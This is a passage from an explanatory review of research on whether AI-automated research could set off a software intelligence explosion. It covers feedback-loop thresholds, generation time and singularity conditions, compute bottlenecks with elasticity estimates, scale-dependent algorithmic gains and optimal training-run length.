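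The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and it assumes AI never fully takes over research. If AI became much better than people at choosing what to investigate, this would appear in the model only as higher efficiency on that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about research.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

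Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress would lead in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can sustain itself now, while people still do much of the work. Their test multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on ability

A product above 1 means that progress would accelerate without more chips, people or other outside inputs. The paper sets the returns to research at 1, because efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the effect of efficiency on ability. Data on past models suggest that doubling effective compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to 6.5 in the paper's formula.

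The remaining number is how much each extra point on the index increases research effort. The product exceeds 1 only if this number is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and at about 15% per point, those points double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 increased its research effort by more than about 15%.

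Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about 48%. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

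The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. A gain on engineering tasks is also larger than the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs compute. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have added only about 4%.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the returns to research. If the returns were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the reported 9% would exceed it. But that conclusion relies on a high estimate of the returns and a survey result that is probably inflated. On these data, the loop was probably not yet sustaining itself.

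The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. A slight improvement adds little when an AI can do only small parts of research, but it may add a lot once the AI can run whole projects. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled is consistent with that result. Anthropic was still adding chips and staff during that time, so its progress could speed up even if the software loop was too weak to keep accelerating without those additions.

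### The time each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, with each small improvement taking effect immediately. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and deploy that system before it can help find the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite in a finite time, called a singularity.

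Ray Solomonoff, who devised the theory of prediction that searches through all programs, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

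In the example, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The example leaves out β, since it assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking. It also assumes that a factory could make a new generation of chips in days and eventually in seconds.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later showed that growth can become infinite in a finite time even if the speed-up isn't exponential. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the *n*th generation works *n*² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and even infinitely many of them take only about 3.3 years in total. But if the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite in a finite time. A hundred generations take about ten years, and 10,000 take about 20.

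Ord generalises this into a theorem. If *T<sub>n</sub>* is the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A<sub>n</sub>* is the improvement it brings, a singularity occurs only if both of these conditions hold:

- the sum of all the *T<sub>n</sub>* is finite
- the sum of all the Δ*A<sub>n</sub>* is infinite

The first condition is much harder to meet, because the rounds have to shrink towards zero length quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Adding the same amount of improvement in every round is then enough. But if every round takes at least a minute, no improvement per round, however large, can produce a singularity.

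Growth can be extremely fast without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose a system starts at level 2, and each three-month round adds the square of its current level. The system goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 within a year. The level stays finite because each round takes a fixed time, whereas a continuous equation with the same rule would predict infinity after six weeks.

Ord thinks this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without a singularity, is the normal outcome once a model allows for generation time. Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign that a singularity is coming. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its ability would grow faster and faster but never become infinite.

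Generation times probably can't fall close to zero. Ord notes that self-improvement loops can take decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, months for better pretraining, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains quickly if nothing else changed.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion would plausibly go through several phases. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a steady but very high rate, as long as each round still multiplies ability by about the same factor. Growth then slows as software approaches its limits.

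The earlier example with *r* at 1.2 shows how much a minimum generation time could matter. Suppose each round doubles efficiency and the first takes six months. Without a minimum, infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years. If a round can't take less than three months, acceleration stops after ten doublings, and efficiency then grows 16-fold a year. If the minimum is one month, acceleration stops after 26 doublings, when software is 67 million times as efficient as at the start, and efficiency then grows about 4,000-fold a year.

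## Whether experiments and training runs hold the loop back

Those examples consider only the supply of researchers. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a developer needs chips to train each successor. The old cost argument was that machine thought would be too expensive. Its strongest modern form is that experiments will remain expensive even if thought becomes almost free.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine the same 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden simulated, while the supply of chips kept growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the AI workers. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit, and one said there was already a backlog waiting for compute. They guessed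 that progress would become between 2 and 20 times as fast. The sample was small and drawn from the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research.

### What research compute buys

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on the training runs that produced their released models. They calculated the chip-hours for each run from its number of operations, then multiplied by a rental price.

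| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, whose cost is very uncertain. Excluding that model's family, the company's share falls to about 12%.

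OpenAI therefore spent roughly $4.5 billion on other research computing. Some of that went to producing training data and to models that OpenAI never released, but the full amount would have paid for more than 900 experiments, each costing 1% as much as the year's final training runs combined.

Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can see which ideas worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell. The spending shows that experiments are worth a lot to a company with today's researchers, but not how many experiments the company could skip if its researchers were much better or more numerous.

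### A ceiling on research

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a formula that combines two inputs:

*R* = [*a* × *K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*) × *L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *R* is total research effort, *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and *a* is the weight of compute. The number ρ determines how easily labour can replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

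Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, so *R* is also 1, and labour then grows while the supply of chips stays fixed. If ρ is negative, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches a ceiling of *a*<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With *a* at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 if σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 32 if σ is about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2).

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
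|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The ceilings also depend on *a*. If compute has a weight of two thirds, they fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 32 to 7.6.

A limit on research effort also limits the speed of progress. Even with effort held at that limit, progress would slow, because ideas get harder to find and the same effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if σ is below 1 and experimental compute is fixed, software progress can accelerate without limit only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually set off an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

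When σ is exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but extra labour counts for less, because the returns to research are multiplied by labour's share of the research budget. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, which would reduce their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate by only a quarter to allow for fixed experimental compute. If they had reduced it by two thirds, their final median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down.

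### What the companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more of it for each researcher, and how much more depends on how well compute can replace researchers. After a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will give each researcher about three times as much compute if σ is 0.5, and ten times as much if σ is 1.

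They analysed the data in two ways. The first counted compute in raw operations and gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute and there would be no bottleneck. The second counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models and gave a σ of −0.10. Operations had become cheaper, but the models had grown so fast that each such experiment cost more relative to a researcher's pay. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

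We can't tell from these data which result is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, the staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that research other than final training runs took about nine times as much compute as the final runs.

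A constant error of this kind would not change σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. By fixing the ratio, Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in their second version. The second version fits the data almost perfectly, but much of that fit is automatic, because they calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to explain research compute.

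The first version has better data. But accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Doing more with fewer experiments

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to such an explosion, but argues that it probably wouldn't take effect until a late stage. Researchers at Epoch AI had used a σ of 0.7, taken from a study of American manufacturing, to conclude that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times.

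Davidson thinks these numbers are weak evidence about AI research. The studies behind them typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not faster or cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Over longer periods, estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because businesses find new ways to use whatever has become plentiful. Fast AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks, though they could need more experiments to find out which reorganisation works.

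He also argues that the low ceilings are implausible in themselves, because AI researchers with unlimited time to think could stop failing experiments early, design better ones, test more ideas on small models and improve every part of the code. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat so, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This relies heavily on judgement, and other people who know the work disagree. With the formula above and 900 times the labour, the interviewees' range of 2 to 20 gives a σ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.93.

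The Forethought interviewees disagreed most about how much it would help to design experiments better. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a better judge could pick more of those. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, better judgement that raised the rate to one in five would produce four times as many improvements with the same chips. Even perfect judgement couldn't produce more than 20 times as many.

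Davidson also points out that efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as ten times as many AI researchers. In the formula, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies research effort by ten, whatever σ is. The bottleneck then disappears, provided that the compute needed per experiment falls as quickly as the compute needed per AI researcher.

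The reply is that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If each test has to use 1% of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its software. Davidson answers that researchers might learn enough from smaller and smaller tests. He adds that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence about the world as a whole, but a single company may have increased its compute for experiments as fast as its models grew, in which case it could still run as many. A company that spends half its compute budget on tests that each use a thousandth of that budget can run 500 of them, whether the budget is $1 million or $1 billion.

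Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides some evidence that small experiments can produce useful improvements. He examined 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute that trained GPT-2, could still have developed half of them. However, among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. The half that could have been developed within these limits could also account for much less than half of the total gain.

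Some work needs few large experiments. One interviewee pointed to fine-tuning, which is brief extra training for a particular job, and to the instructions and software around a model, which AI researchers could refine using little compute. Davidson thinks only one such route has to succeed. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, on unchanged hardware, at 10% to 40%. He also says a σ of 0.83 would give much the same results as a σ of 1 until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But the table shows a threefold difference between the two at 1,000 times the labour, so the bottleneck could slow progress a great deal well before it stopped the acceleration.

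### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if their results carry over to large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, treats this as a key point in the dispute. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A researcher who tested it only on the small models could have abandoned a very good idea.

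Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that this is a general problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to account for the 22,000-fold rise in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, much less than the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes added, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

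Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the compute that developers used in 2023, the transformer's advantage there is 352-fold. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360-fold, counted in doublings. For a much smaller training run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

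If this is right, part of what looks like steady invention comes from using more chips. A developer that stopped inventing anything in 2023 and trained the same kind of transformer with more compute every year would appear to make its software 63% more efficient a year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement over an ordinary transformer. Estimates of returns to research that include such gains would overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

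The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in these tests had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 result is a long extrapolation that depends heavily on the slope of the LSTM trend. The experiments also didn't cover data or reasoning models. Large gains at scale may also be detectable earlier, at smaller scales. By the same estimates, transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 levels of compute, so researchers could see their advantage without a modern cluster.

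Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what scale-dependent methods could do to a software loop:

ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. If both are 100, ability is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because min(1,000, 100) is still 100. The better algorithms become useful only as training compute grows. Doubling *T* to 200 would raise ability to 40,000, and the better algorithms would keep helping until *T* reached 1,000. If ability were *A* × *T*, as most models of an explosion assume, the same improvement in algorithms would have multiplied ability by ten immediately.

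*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithms improve because companies invest in compute, so progress slows when the growth of compute slows. The model assumes that a software explosion won't happen, so its forecasts can't be evidence against one.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading of Gundlach's results. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for other methods. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AIs could look for methods that get more from the compute they have, as university researchers already do. The large gains in the NanoGPT speedrun are somewhat encouraging, but most of them came from borrowed ideas, and AIs working alone at the frontier would soon run out of ideas to borrow.

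### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that further arguments from existing data would settle little, and proposed experiments instead. In one, organisers would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovered. Others would test whether methods that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones, or measure how much software progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill warned that the most informative tests of scale would need training runs that only a few companies can afford.

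Gundlach and colleagues have since run tests of scale, but only with small models. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial that assigns labour and compute at random among the things they would like companies to do. The nearest substitute is METR's (2026) speedrun comparison, in which each agent could divide a single budget between thinking and experiments. METR did not vary the two separately, so the results don't show what σ is.

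Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. The answers would have to be very accurate to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the staff alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if σ is 1. Yet if σ is 0.5, adding staff can never more than double research effort, while if σ is 1 there is no ceiling. The difference becomes obvious only when labour changes a lot. With 100 times the labour, research effort would nearly double if σ is 0.5 and rise tenfold if σ is 1. No company could hire that many extra people for a trial, but using AI labour instead, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, could make a test on that scale affordable.

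### The time a training run takes

Generation time depends partly on how long it takes to train a new model. Epoch AI points out that companies trailing the leaders would need perhaps three months for a new training run, even if they knew at once how to reproduce a rival's innovation. An AI that discovered the same innovation would have to wait just as long for its own training run.

Training runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a long run commits a developer to the methods and chips available at its start while better ones appear, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. If the recent trend continues, the largest runs will reach that limit in 2027, with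 a range of 2025 to 2029.

A short calculation gives the same limit. Suppose a run has to finish on a certain date. If it lasts *t* years, it uses methods and chips that are *t* years old, so its effective compute is proportional to:

*t* × e<sup>−*gt*</sup>

Here *g* is the combined yearly growth of software efficiency and chip performance per dollar, in natural logarithms. The expression is largest when *t* is 1/*g*. If software becomes three times as efficient each year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.35-fold, *g* is about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months.

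The same calculation suggests that faster software progress would shorten training runs, because a developer would stop sooner and start again with better methods. If AI made software progress eight times as fast, as Davidson and Houlden expect at the start of their simulation, the best length would fall to about 40 days. But on the same chips, a 40-day run uses only about 15% as much computation as one of 8.6 months, so some of the gain in efficiency would shorten training instead of making the model more capable. If a developer doubled its training efficiency in every round and also halved the length of the run, each model would take less time to train than the last but use no more effective compute. To train better models, the developer would have to shorten its runs more slowly than its efficiency improved.
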